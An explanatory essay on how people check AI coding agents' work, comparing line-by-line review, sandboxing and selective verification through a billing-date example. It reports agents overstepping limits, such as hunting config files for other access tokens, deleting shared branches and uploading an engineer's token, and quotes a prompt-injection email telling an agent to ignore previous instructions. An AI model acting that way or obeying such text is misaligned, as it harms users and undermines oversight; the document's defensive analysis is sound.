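# Checking the Work of AI Agents: Line-by-Line Review, Sandboxes and Selective Verification

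## What AI agents do and what there is to check

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool, reads the result and chooses again. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Unlike a chatbot, which gives a person text to act on, an agent edits files, runs commands and sends messages itself. The AI company Anthropic, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), analysed millions of interactions with agents and found uses ranging from sorting email to cyber espionage. Most of the evidence on how well agents work, however, comes from programming.

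Agents produce work faster than people can read it, and some of that work is wrong. Does a person have to check all of it, or does running the agent in a sandbox make some of the checking unnecessary? A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system or a separate machine limits which files, networks and credentials (passwords and access keys) the agent can reach. People who argue about this often mean different kinds of checking, such as approving commands or reading finished code, and an answer that is right for one can be wrong for the other.

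### How the loop works

Suppose a company invoices each customer monthly, on the day of the month they signed up. Customers who joined on the 31st get no invoice in shorter months. A programmer asks a coding agent to fix the date error.

Coding agents differ in detail, but the core is much the same. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for Codex CLI, OpenAI's agent for work on a programmer's own machine:

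1. The agent's software builds a prompt from the programmer's request, some standing instructions and a list of the tools that the model may use.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a tool call. A tool call is a request to do something, such as search the code for the function that calculates invoice dates.
3. The software carries out the tool call and adds its output to the end of the prompt.
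4. The model reads the longer prompt and produces the next tool call, and so on.
5. The loop stops when the model produces a message with no tool call, for instance "I fixed the invoice dates". Control then goes back to the programmer.

One request can set off hundreds of tool calls, according to Bolin. Even a small one takes several. For the request "fix the failing tests", Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a guide to that company's coding agent, gives six steps: run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them, and run the tests again. (A test suite is a collection of small programs that run the code on known inputs and compare what comes out with what should come out.)

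Agents follow the same loop outside programming. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent that files receipts from a business trip. It reads each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense. When the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent stops to ask whether it should look up the expense policy before trying again.

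Suppose the billing agent runs about 200 commands. It edits 600 lines of code and writes a script that goes through the customer database and recalculates every customer's next invoice date. That is a lot of code for a date error, but agents tend to write long fixes. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared agents' fixes with the reference fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real bug reports, and found that the agents' fixes were consistently longer.

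### Actions and results

The 200 commands are actions, the steps the agent took through its tools. The 600 lines and the script are the result, which the agent hands over at the end. The closing message doesn't reliably describe either. Bolin points out that a coding agent's main output is often the code on the machine; the message signals that the loop has ended. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the agent as handing back "something it believes works", which leaves the user to check it.

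An agent's actions can cause harm when they run, and its result can cause harm when somebody uses it. Either can be harmful when the other is not. The agent might delete a colleague's unfinished work and then deliver a flawless fix. A reviewer who reads all 600 lines will find nothing wrong, because the deletion isn't in them. Or all 200 commands might be harmless (reading files, editing inside the project folder, running tests) and the invoices still come out wrong. A programmer who approved the commands one at a time would have learned very little about the invoices.

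In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) build this distinction into a scale of autonomy from level 0 (autocomplete) to level 5 (an agent that starts tasks on its own). At level 3, a person supervises the session and approves individual commands or risky steps. At level 4, the person approves only the finished outcome, such as a deployed app or a pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues can review before anyone merges it into the shared code). The levels describe how someone uses an agent, so the same agent can run at level 2 for one task and level 4 for another.

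It is easy to confuse approving an agent's actions with reviewing its finished work. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that, on most subscription plans, a second model now approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Adobe and Nuro, two of the customers that Anthropic describes, have handed over the approval of actions, but people there still review the agents' finished pull requests.

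The text of the billing script is part of the result, and a reviewer can take time to read it. Running the script is an action, and running it on the live database changes customers' records immediately. The distinction between result and action nearly disappears when an agent handles email, because the message is the result and sending it is the action.

### When someone can check

The earliest point at which a person can check an agent's work is before it acts, usually through a permission prompt, a request to approve a single action. In Claude Code's Manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Anthropic's documentation on permissions explains that the prompt shows the proposed action, followed by the user's options. Users can also set rules by type of action. *Trustworthy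 agents in practice*, a post by Anthropic, gives the example of a user who lets the agent read a calendar freely but wants to approve each invitation before it goes out. The same post describes a variant in which the agent presents its whole plan for the user to edit or approve, instead of requesting approval for dozens of separate steps.

The programmer can also check the agent's work after a run, while it is still on the programmer's machine. They can look through the log of commands, try the program, and undo what looks wrong. How useful this is depends on what the agent changed. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic warns in its guide that this does not work for actions on remote systems such as databases and deployments. If the agent has already altered the live customer database, the programmer can find the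 damage only after it has happened.

The last moment to check an agent's work is before someone merges, sends or publishes it. In programming, this check happens in a pull request. GitHub, the site where many programmers keep their shared code, gives catching bugs before they reach the main version as one reason for using pull requests in *About pull requests*. Besides the changed lines, the reviewer can see automated tests and builds for the same change in a tab described in GitHub's *Pull requests*. For a contract draft or a report, the equivalent is reading it before sending it out.

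A sandbox is in force for the whole run rather than at any one of these moments, and nobody has to read anything for it to work. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* contrasts supervising what an agent does with limiting what it can do.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons, with examples from an internal log of incidents.

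**Overeager behaviour** is when an agent understands the goal but goes further towards it than the user would allow. In one logged case, an agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens that might work. This is hard to catch because it looks like ordinary problem-solving. Anthropic also attributes three past incidents to overeagerness: an agent deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code store after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to run migrations, which are scripts that restructure a database, against a production database.

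In an **honest mistake**, the agent misjudges an action's blast radius, which is everything the action could damage if it goes wrong. For example, the agent might take a shared resource for a test copy, or somebody else's branch for its own.

**Prompt injection** is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material the agent will read, to try to get the agent to follow them. The example in *Trustworthy agents in practice* is an email containing a command to ignore previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an outside address.

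An agent with a **misaligned model** pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in spring 2026 that it did not see this in practice, though it tests every model for it before release. This is limited evidence because it is a developer's statement about its own models at one point in time.

The list leaves out risks from users. When Anthropic wrote about containment in May 2026, it sorted the risks into model misbehaviour, external attackers and user misuse, which includes users carelessly telling an agent to run a destructive command they don't understand. The incident log also comes from inside one company, so although it is good evidence that these things happen, it can't be used to estimate how often they happen elsewhere.

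An agent can also produce a wrong result without doing anything dangerous. Wang and colleagues define verification as a user's ability to judge whether an agent's output is correct with respect to the task, including requirements that nobody wrote down. In the billing program, suppose the agent moves the invoice to the last day of any month that is too short. A customer who joined on 31 January now gets an invoice on 28 February, as intended. But the program works out each new date by adding a month to the previous one, so later invoices go out on 28 March, 28 April and so on, and never return to the 31st. None of the agent's commands did any harm, and the test it wrote for February passes. Wang and colleagues argue that tests stop being independent evidence when the same AI has written both the tests and the code, because the user must then also check whether the tests capture what the user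 wanted.

### What could go wrong with the billing fix

During the run:

- The agent tries out its script, and the configuration file that it found points to the live customer database. The script overwrites thousands of invoice dates before anyone has read a line of it.
- A trial run of the billing program emails real invoices to real customers.
- The tests need a password that the agent doesn't have. It finds another employee's and uses that.
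- The agent deletes a folder that it takes for its own leftovers.
- A web page about date formats contains an injected instruction, and the agent uploads customer records to a stranger's server.

A sandbox would stop most of this if it had no access to the live database, the mail system or the open internet, and contained no employee passwords. It would not stop the agent from deleting the folder if the folder were inside the sandbox.

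After the company has accepted the change:

- Invoices drift from the 31st to the 28th, as above, and nobody notices until customers complain.
- A programmer runs the script on the live database, this time on purpose and with full permission. Some customers had agreed a different billing day with the sales staff, and the script wipes out those dates.
- Somewhere in the 600 lines the agent has removed a check on who is asking, and customers can open one another's invoices.
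- The code now calculates the date in two places. A year later someone corrects one of them.

The sandbox does not protect against these, because the company itself has moved the change out of the sandbox. Approving the 200 commands one by one would probably not have helped either.

### Four views on how much to check

Some people think a person should read the whole result before anyone uses it (line-by-line review), because somebody has to understand the billing code and answer for it. Others would confine the agent so tightly that no single action can do serious harm, then let it work without asking permission. A third group wants to replace most of the reading with other evidence that the result is right, such as tests, mathematical proofs and reviews by other models. A fourth group favors selective verification, which means deciding how closely to check each action or result based on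 how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A reviewer would then read the database script slowly and carefully, but might not read a reworded label on the invoice at all.

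## The case for reading every line

A programmer who takes the first view would read the database script and all 600 lines of the billing fix before anyone ran or merged them, even if the tests passed and a sandbox was available.

### Two forms of the rule

The strict rule is to read everything the agent produced. A weaker rule is to accept nothing that you could not explain.

The weaker rule comes from a dispute over the term "vibe coding". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined it in February 2025 for a way of programming in which he accepted every change the model proposed, stopped reading the diffs (the lists of lines added and removed) and pasted error messages back in until they went away. He was talking about weekend projects, but within weeks people were using the term for any programming with AI help. Willison (2025) objected in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but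 vibe coding rocks)*, reserving the term for building software without reviewing the code. His "golden rule" for production code was not to commit anything to his repository (the project's store of code) unless he could explain exactly what it did to somebody else. If a model wrote every line, but the programmer reviewed it, tested it and could explain it, he called that software development.

In the same post, Willison wrote that programmers need to read the code, so in 2025 he held something close to both rules. By August 2026 he no longer thought that every line needed reading. He meant the golden rule only for production code. He recommended vibe coding for low-stakes experiments and had published more than 80 of his own.

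A programmer can follow either rule while breaking the other. One might be able to explain the billing fix after reading its main function, trying out some dates and asking the agent about the rest, without looking at 200 lines of test data. Another might scroll through all 600 lines and have no idea why an invoice moves to the 28th, which satisfies the strict rule but breaks the weaker one. The strict rule takes more work but doesn't guarantee more understanding, so the most demanding version of this view requires following both rules.

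### Code that looks right and tests that pass

Reviewers have long treated tidy, well-commented code with clear names as a rough sign that a stranger took care over it. That inference is much weaker for agents, which write tidy code whether or not it is correct. Linebender, a group of open-source graphics projects, gives this as a reason for its policy on AI contributions. According to the policy, language models make mistakes that are hard to track down, and they mimic high-effort contributors so well that maintainers (the people who look after a project) feel pressured to give the sender the benefit of the doubt.

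If wrong code looked wrong, skimming would be enough. In the billing program, the faulty line adds one month to the previous invoice date. It is short and readable, and it is probably what most people would write first. To see the problem, a reader has to follow one customer from January through February and into March. Someone who reads slowly has a chance of doing that. Someone who skims, or who watches a demonstration that stops in February, has almost none. (How often careful reviewers do catch such things is a question for experiments, and a later section takes it up.)

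The second argument is that a reader can notice faults that nobody thought to test for. The agent wrote a test for February, and it passes. But somewhere in the 600 lines, the agent also removed the check on who is asking. A test would catch the removal only if somebody had already written one in which a customer tries to open another customer's invoice. A reader can see the deleted lines in the diff.

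*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman without software training who used coding agents to build a platform for a healthcare practice, covering notes, scheduling and payroll. She couldn't review the code, so she relied on tests, automatic monitors and other agents that reviewed the work. Several monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so missing checks weren't counted.

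A competent programmer who read the code for that report would have had a fair chance of spotting the bad denominator. This is an argument for reading the tests and monitors as well as the program. Ferris and Bonilla, however, think exhaustive review is unreliable as the only form of control, because some operators can't read code and agents can produce more than even experts can inspect. Their evidence is also limited to one case with one operator.

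Reading every line can also miss problems that depend on facts outside the text. Nothing in the script shows that some customers had agreed a different billing day with the sales staff, so a reviewer who didn't know about those agreements could read it ten times and still approve it. The case for reading every line is strongest when the reviewer knows the business as well as the programming language.

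### Somebody has to answer for the work

Nobody can sue an agent, dismiss it or take away its licence. If an agent gets invoices wrong, a person will have to explain why. People who favour reading every line say that nobody can honestly vouch for work they haven't read.

Open-source projects have had to turn this into written rules, because strangers send them code that a few maintainers must then support. Drupal, which makes software for building websites, wants every contribution to be "something a real person stands behind". Other projects specify what that involves.

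LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers (programs that turn source code into machine instructions), has adopted the strict rule. Contributors must read and review all text and code from a language model before asking anyone else in the project to look at it. The weaker rule applies too, since contributors count as the author, are fully accountable for the work, and should be able to answer questions about it. LLVM tells newcomers to start with contributions small enough to understand fully. It bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval, except for a bot that maintains some build files. It also forbids using AI on problems labeled "good first issue", because those are meant to help newcomers learn.

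LLVM has this strict rule mainly because a contributor who sends in unreviewed output leaves a maintainer to do the work the contributor skipped. LLVM calls this an "extractive contribution", and it wants each contribution to be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it. The rule is therefore partly meant to make the person who ran the agent read the output first.

Other projects have adopted the wording. The *AI/LLM tool policy* of PROJ, a library that converts map coordinates, includes the same requirement nearly word for word, and the *Governance ai policy* of webpack, a tool that packages JavaScript, repeats the passage on extractive contributions.

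The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* requires the person who submits code to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for the contribution. An agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code, because only a human can legally do so. The document followed a discussion at the kernel's 2025 Maintainers Summit, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* also requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review. The guidelines don't cover spelling corrections or purely mechanical changes such as renaming a variable.

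curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over networks, is more relaxed. It accepts code written with AI help if the code meets the project's normal requirements, which include clear writing, documentation and tests. Its guidelines for pull requests don't tell contributors to read every line. They do include the rule of thumb that if someone can spot the AI's help, the contributor has more work to do. curl is much stricter about bug reports. Anyone who finds a problem with an AI tool must verify it personally and write the report in their own words, and curl immediately bans people who send in invented ones.

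The database engine SQLite takes the strictest position. *sqlite AGENTS.md* (Willison, 2026) quotes the project's instructions for agents: "SQLite does not accept agentic code." The developers removed "(currently)" from an earlier version of that sentence to make it stronger. They will look at a patch as a demonstration of a possible fix, and they accept bug reports from agents that include a test case reproducing the problem. In May 2026 SQLite opened a separate forum for machine-generated reports. But its refusal is weaker evidence about agents than it first appears, because SQLite was never very open to outside code. It also rejects pull requests from people unless they have a prior agreement, legal paperwork that puts the work in the public domain, or both. Otherwise, the developers may still review a short, well-written pull request as a proof of concept, but they then rewrite the changes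 themselves.

None of these projects can observe whether a contributor has read the code. They can only ask questions and see whether the answers make sense. LLVM therefore strongly recommends that contributors write their own descriptions of a change, and kernel maintainers may ask for a fuller explanation to check that the sender understands the code. LLVM and the kernel have written down the strict rule but can enforce only the weaker one. Their policies show what maintainers want from contributors, but they are not evidence that code gets better when contributors comply.

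Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness, but it generally doesn't require a person to check each output. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures in proportion to the risk. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The rules are stricter for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, though some law enforcement and border uses can be exempt.

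Article 14 doesn't apply yet either, because the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026. An agent that fixes invoice dates would probably not count as high-risk even then.

Courts have gone further with lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. The judge saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file. Two years later, in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which nearly all the quotations from earlier cases were made up. The court wrote that no filing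 should contain a citation that the responsible lawyer has not personally read and verified.

This strict rule suits citations very well. A brief has perhaps a few dozen of them, and looking one up takes minutes and settles whether the case exists. Checking a sample isn't enough, since a lawyer who checks nine citations out of ten can still mislead the court with the tenth. Code is different because there is far more of it, and a person can read a faulty line without noticing the fault. The court cases are good evidence that "the AI wrote it" is no excuse, but not that reading every line of a program is the best way to meet the same responsibility.

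### What people lose when they stop reading

The last argument for reading every line is that programmers who no longer read a system gradually stop understanding it. They then can't repair it, extend it or tell when an agent has broken it.

Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, tested part of this with 54 computer science students. Each had up to 50 minutes to build a web-based variant of tic-tac-toe with a five-by-five board and two symbols placed per turn. The researchers randomly assigned each student one of two AI tools, both running GPT-4.1. One was an agent that edited the student's files directly and showed each edit for approval. The other was a chatbot that couldn't see the student's code and gave only short, generic snippets, so students using it had to write or adapt the code themselves.

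The students then answered twelve questions about their own code, of which they could see only the snippets in the questions. Finally, they had 20 minutes to extend their game with a new way to win, coloured symbols and a reset button. Both groups had only the chatbot for this part. The instructions for the first task had not mentioned the questions or the extension.

The students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately. They then did worse on three of the four kinds of question:

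| Question about the student's own code | Agent group | Chatbot group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which of these names appear in your code? | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Which of these two snippets is yours? | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| What would happen if this piece changed? | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The most striking result is in the second row, where students in the agent group were not much better at picking their own program from two snippets than if they had guessed, which would give 0.50. The third row is the most relevant to Willison's golden rule, because it comes close to measuring whether the student could explain the code.

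On the extension task, the agent group's lead shrank to about 4 percentage points, a difference well within chance (p = 0.71). Balepur and colleagues estimate that the better program the agent had left its users to build on raised their scores by about 18 points, while their weaker grasp of it lowered them by about 20. Those estimates are less secure than the comparison between the groups, because the researchers did not assign comprehension at random. With so few students, the true difference on the extension task could plausibly be anywhere from 16 points against the agent group to 24 points in its favour.

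The study is only indirect evidence for reading every line, because it compares people who wrote most of their code with people who had an agent write it, not readers with non-readers. Results within the agent group hint that reading helps. The seven students who accepted edits one file at a time averaged 0.78 on the questions, and the six who let edits through automatically averaged 0.62. The chatbot group averaged about 0.84. Some of the gap within the agent group probably existed from the start, since the more careful students had also done better on a web programming quiz beforehand. Someone can also click "accept" on every file without reading much. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if reading recovers some, but not all, of the understanding that comes from writing.

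The participants were students working on a small game for a couple of hours, with a model that was already old in 2026. A better model might have given them more correct code, but it's not obvious why it would have helped them remember that code. The experiment didn't test what happens to a professional team over a year.

Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, argues in *The Tower Keeps Rising* (quoted in Willison, 2026) that a team's software project depends on a shared understanding of what its concepts mean, where its boundaries are and who owns what. People rarely write this down in one place, and they learn much of it from having to work with each other's code. Before agents, a programmer who wanted to change a colleague's storage layer usually had to read the colleague's code, ask questions and perhaps talk to another team that depended on it. Ronacher grants that much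 of this slowness was waste, but he writes that "this friction synchronizes people," because some of it was how programmers passed on their understanding and found out whether they still agreed.

An agent can change the storage layer without any of those conversations. The change may be correct, but the two programmers may now have different ideas of how the system works and no occasion to notice. Osmani similarly observes in *Agentic Code Review* that teams used to learn how their system fitted together as a side effect of reading each other's pull requests.

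Ronacher draws on experience and doesn't offer measurements. In *The Friction Is Your Judgment*, a talk with his colleague Cristina Poncela, he described more than a year of building with agents, with "moments of huge leverage and moments of real mess". His argument supports reading that keeps colleagues synchronised. A programmer who reads every line of an agent's output alone doesn't achieve this, because a colleague has to read it too, or at least discuss it with the programmer.

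### Five hours a day

The obvious objection to reading every line is the time it takes. Suppose a programmer with an agent produces 2,000 lines a day and can read carefully at 400 lines an hour. Both figures are illustrative, but they don't seem unrealistic. Reading then takes five hours, which leaves three hours of an eight-hour day for deciding what to build, instructing the agent, testing and meetings. If a colleague also reads the code before it is merged, the two of them spend ten hours reading each day's output.

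Some programmers produce more than that. Ferris and Bonilla cite a programmer in an interview study who committed a few hundred lines a week before using coding agents and between 10,000 and 20,000 after. At 400 lines an hour, reading that much would take 25 to 50 hours a week. Even at twice that speed, reading 20,000 lines would take more than half the working week.

Osmani explains that code review usually kept up in the past, without anyone planning for it, because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Review often can't keep up now. Loy (2026) reports in *coding too fast to collaborate* that many teams have kept human review anyway, to protect quality and to spread knowledge of the code. As a result, review has become the bottleneck in delivering software.

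People who want to read every line reply that the calculation should start from how much a programmer can read, not how much the agent can produce. If a programmer can review code well for two hours a day, at 400 lines an hour, they would have the agent produce 800 lines a day, even if it could produce more. threedots.tech's *understanding code is bottleneck* argues that what matters is how much code "you can take accountability for". Willison quotes a post by the software developer Jon Udell whose title adapts an old joke, in which a patient complains that it hurts when agents create unreviewable pull requests and the doctor tells him not to do that.

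The programmer Christoph Nakazawa reviews all the code that OpenAI's Codex writes for him, even though he finds that Codex with GPT 5.5 consistently gets solutions right on the first attempt. He also finds that he is ineffective when he runs several agent sessions in the same project at once.

The other part of the reply is to keep each change small. curl asks contributors to submit each bug fix separately. Its guidelines describe how annoying it is to receive a huge patch that fixes eleven problems when people disagree with ten of the fixes and a maintainer has to extract the one worth having. It's FOSS reported that an early draft of LLVM's policy would have limited newcomers to 150 lines of code, not counting tests. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer could read that much code in less than 25 minutes.

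Small changes are easier to follow and reject, but splitting up the work doesn't make it shorter. Ten changes of 200 lines take the same five hours to review as one change of 2,000, so saving time requires having less code. This is probably possible, since agents' fixes tend to be longer than necessary. The billing agent wrote 600 lines for a date error, and its user could reasonably ask for a shorter fix before reading any of them. Shorter code may also be easier to understand. Among the students who used the agent in the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, those with fewer lines in their main file understood their code better, though this is only a correlation in a group of 27.

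Reading every line limits how much code a team takes on, and there is a financial argument for producing less as well. James Shore, whom Willison also quotes, points out that a team must maintain whatever it writes. If it doubles its output and each piece of code costs as much to maintain as before, its maintenance bill doubles too.

Reading every line slows a team down, and the delay can do serious harm. The engineer Charity Majors, in another post that Willison quotes, thinks both camps are right to be afraid. Teams that ship code faster than their engineers can read it end up with "systems nobody understands", and teams that hold back may go out of business before things settle down. Reading is easy to justify for the billing fix alone, because it would take an hour and a half, plus time for the script, and a mistake could reach every customer. The rule is harder to justify when a company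 applies it to everything its agents could write, because the company then gives up most of the extra output it bought the agents for.

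## The case for confining the agent

A programmer who favours confinement would run the billing agent somewhere it can't reach the live customer database, the mail server or anyone's passwords, and then let it work without approving each of its 200 commands or even watching them run. They think limits set once, before the run, protect better than answering the same approval prompt 200 times.

### Limits instead of questions

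Two companies that make coding agents say that people who constantly approve permission prompts may stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) calls this approval fatigue. Haugland (2026), in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, reports the same problem with Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and adds that it gets worse when engineers run several agents at once. Both companies were presenting a new sandbox, so they had a reason to stress the problem.

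Even an attentive user sees only the text of a command. A harmless-looking command to run the test suite starts whatever programs the test files name, and one of them might connect to the live database. A sandbox restricts the program while it runs, so according to Anthropic, its boundary holds "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

The limits also work regardless of why the agent misbehaves. A user reading prompts has to recognise an overeager agent, an honest mistake and an injected instruction, which can all look like ordinary work. Anthropic points out that a password kept out of the sandbox can't leak from there, whether through a user, the model or an attacker. OpenAI's *Sandbox* similarly says that the user relies on enforced limits as well as on the agent's intentions.

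Anthropic divides the risk of an agent into how likely it is to fail and how much damage a failure could do. Better training and safeguards have made failures less likely, the company wrote in May 2026, but the possible damage keeps growing as agents get more access. Its developers now routinely give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, a level of access the company would have rejected a year earlier. Confinement limits the possible damage, so it is useful even when the failure rate is unknown.

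However, a fixed limit applies regardless of an action's purpose. It will block a harmless download from an unlisted site but let the agent delete a colleague's unfinished work if that work is in the project folder.

### How a coding sandbox works

Suppose the billing agent runs the test suite in Claude Code's sandbox on the programmer's machine. Claude Code starts the command with reduced rights, using the Seatbelt framework on a Mac or the bubblewrap tool on Linux.

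**Files.** By default, the command can write to the project folder and a temporary folder. It can read almost any file on the computer, including those with passwords and keys, unless the user blocks access. Some files in the project folder stay read-only, such as Claude Code's settings and the scripts that Git (the program that tracks versions of the code) runs automatically. A command that could change those files could give itself more access or plant code that later runs outside the sandbox.

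A sandboxed command can reach the network only through a proxy, a program that passes requests on. When a command tries to download a software package, the proxy checks the site's name against a list of allowed sites, which starts empty. If the site isn't on the list, someone or something else has to decide whether to allow it. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user. Because the proxy runs outside the sandbox, the agent's commands can't simply rewrite its rules.

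A test suite can start dozens of other programs (child processes), and those can start more. The operating system applies the same limits to all of them, so a script the agent wrote a minute ago has no more access than the command that launched it. Codex and Cursor work the same way. A list of approved commands gives weaker protection, because an approved command can start a program that isn't on the list. Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing* explains that the company built a sandbox instead of developing very detailed lists of this kind.

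File limits and network limits depend on each other. If the network is open, an agent could read a key and send it to a stranger. If file access is unrestricted, the agent could alter a program that runs outside the sandbox and use it to reach the network.

**Credentials.** OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any credentials in its environment. They are safest outside the sandbox, but the billing agent still needs an access token to upload its fix to GitHub. In Claude Code's cloud version, the sandbox holds only a substitute credential that works with an outside proxy. The proxy checks that the agent is uploading to the branch chosen for that session, attaches the real token and forwards the request. On the programmer's own machine, Claude Code can give commands a placeholder, which a proxy replaces with the real token only for sites that the user has approved.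 Codex's cloud version provides secrets while it installs the software a project needs and removes them before the agent starts.

An agent can't copy a token it never sees, but it can still use the token for anything the proxy allows, including uploading bad code if the proxy permits uploads.

Sandbox defaults differ between products. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in tools for editing files and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and local add-on programs that connect it to other services run with the user's full access. Codex turns its sandbox on automatically. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the sandbox limits writing to the active workspace and blocks network access unless the user enables it.

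### Types of sandbox

The sandboxes that Claude Code, Codex and Cursor use on a programmer's machine work at the level of the process, meaning a running program. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* compares this approach with stronger ones:

| Type | What is inside | What separates it from the programmer's machine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Process sandbox | Individual commands, or the whole agent program | Rules about files and network access, on the same operating system |
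| Container | The agent and its development tools | A separate set of files, but a shared kernel (the core of the operating system) |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system | A separate kernel, usually on the same hardware |
| Cloud session | A complete working environment | A different computer, run by the provider |

A process sandbox starts quickly and lets the agent use the programmer's own tools, but the agent can also reach any of the programmer's files that nobody thought to hide. With a container, the programmer chooses which files to bring in. The rest don't exist for the agent, according to *Alternatives*, from the documentation of workmux, a tool for running coding agents side by side.

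Containers work less well when the agent needs to start containers of its own, for instance to run a test database. Docker, the company behind the most widely used container software, explains that starting containers from inside a container requires a privileged mode that greatly weakens the isolation. Its product for coding agents therefore uses small virtual machines. Each has its own kernel and a private copy of Docker's software, so the agent can start containers without access to the programmer's copy.

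Anthropic considers a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation, but also rates it the most work to set up. Cursor's developers considered virtual machines for the Mac and rejected them, because they started too slowly and used too much memory. Cloud sessions need almost no setup, though the company's code then has to be on somebody else's computer. (The agent sends the files it reads to the model's provider in any case, and no type of sandbox changes that.)

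For everyday work with a programmer nearby, a process sandbox is probably enough. Anthropic advises against relying on Claude Code's command sandbox alone for unattended runs, because too much of the agent remains outside it. Stronger sandboxes are also available for work other than programming. For example, Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, runs in a full virtual machine.

### What the 84% figure measures

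Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing "safely reduces permission prompts by 84%" in its internal use. If the billing agent would otherwise have stopped for approval 100 times, the same reduction would leave 16 prompts.

The figure measures interruptions. Anthropic doesn't give the number of users or sessions, or explain how it made the comparison. It also doesn't compare how often agents did harm with and without the sandbox, which matters more. The safety claim therefore rests on how the sandbox works, not on a count of incidents. Fewer prompts can't establish safety on their own, since a company could eliminate prompts by turning them off.

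The figure also doesn't measure whether the agents' code was correct or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. They might, because there are fewer prompts and a larger share of them concern something unusual, such as leaving the sandbox.

Cursor reports a smaller effect, with sandboxed agents stopping 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. The two numbers aren't comparable, since neither company describes its baseline in detail, and Cursor's users may already have been approving many commands automatically. Both results make it plausible that sandboxes spare people many approval requests, which each company needed to show to get programmers to use them.

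### Making mistakes cheap to undo

Another way to limit damage is to let the agent act and make its actions easy to reverse. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed this in *GoEX*, arguing that people often find it easier to judge an action after seeing its effect than to judge the code beforehand. Checking afterwards is safe only if the user can undo the action or the possible damage is limited.

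The prototype used Git to restore files. For databases, it used transactions, which are groups of changes that a database can cancel before making them permanent. For online services, a language model wrote a second request to reverse the first.

Current coding agents mostly use simpler methods, such as Claude Code's saved copies of files, described earlier. OpenAI advises Codex users to start on a separate branch with no unsaved work and to commit (save a version in Git) often so they can go back in small steps. Codex's recommended setting also depends on whether edits can be undone. It lets the agent edit files in a folder tracked by Git or a similar program, and otherwise limits it to read-only access.

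A disposable environment is cruder but more thorough. Docker (2026) promises that the programmer's machine stays untouched when an agent installs packages, changes settings or deletes files in a sandbox. The programmer can throw the sandbox away and start another instead of working out which of 200 commands caused the damage. But programmers usually give the sandbox access to the real project folder because they want to keep the agent's work. Anthropic warns that an agent can still change the code in that folder if it has write access, so the programmer also needs a separate copy of the folder or a recent commit.

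An agent's mistakes also get harder to undo with time. Suppose the agent overwrites invoice dates in the live customer database on Monday and someone notices on Thursday. Restoring a backup from before the mistake would bring back the old dates but erase the records of every customer who signed up since.

### The billing agent in a sandbox

Suppose the programmer gives the billing agent a disposable virtual machine. It contains a copy of the code and a test database of invented customers, and it has no mail server, no real passwords and no route to the company's network.

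In the sandbox, the agent tries its script and ruins 3,000 invoice dates, but the customers are fictitious and the programmer reloads the test database in a minute or two. The agent deletes a folder it mistakes for its own leftovers, and the programmer restores it from Git. A trial run of the billing program tries to send invoices, but the connection fails. The agent also looks for another employee's password and doesn't find one. The programmer may not even need to know about these mistakes, some of which could have taken days to fix and required an apology to every customer if they had happened outside the sandbox.

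A sandbox does not fix the formula. Invoices still drift from the 31st to the 28th, because the arithmetic gives the same answer in a virtual machine as on the company's server. The company ran the agent to get the 600 lines, and when it takes them out of the sandbox, the error comes with them.

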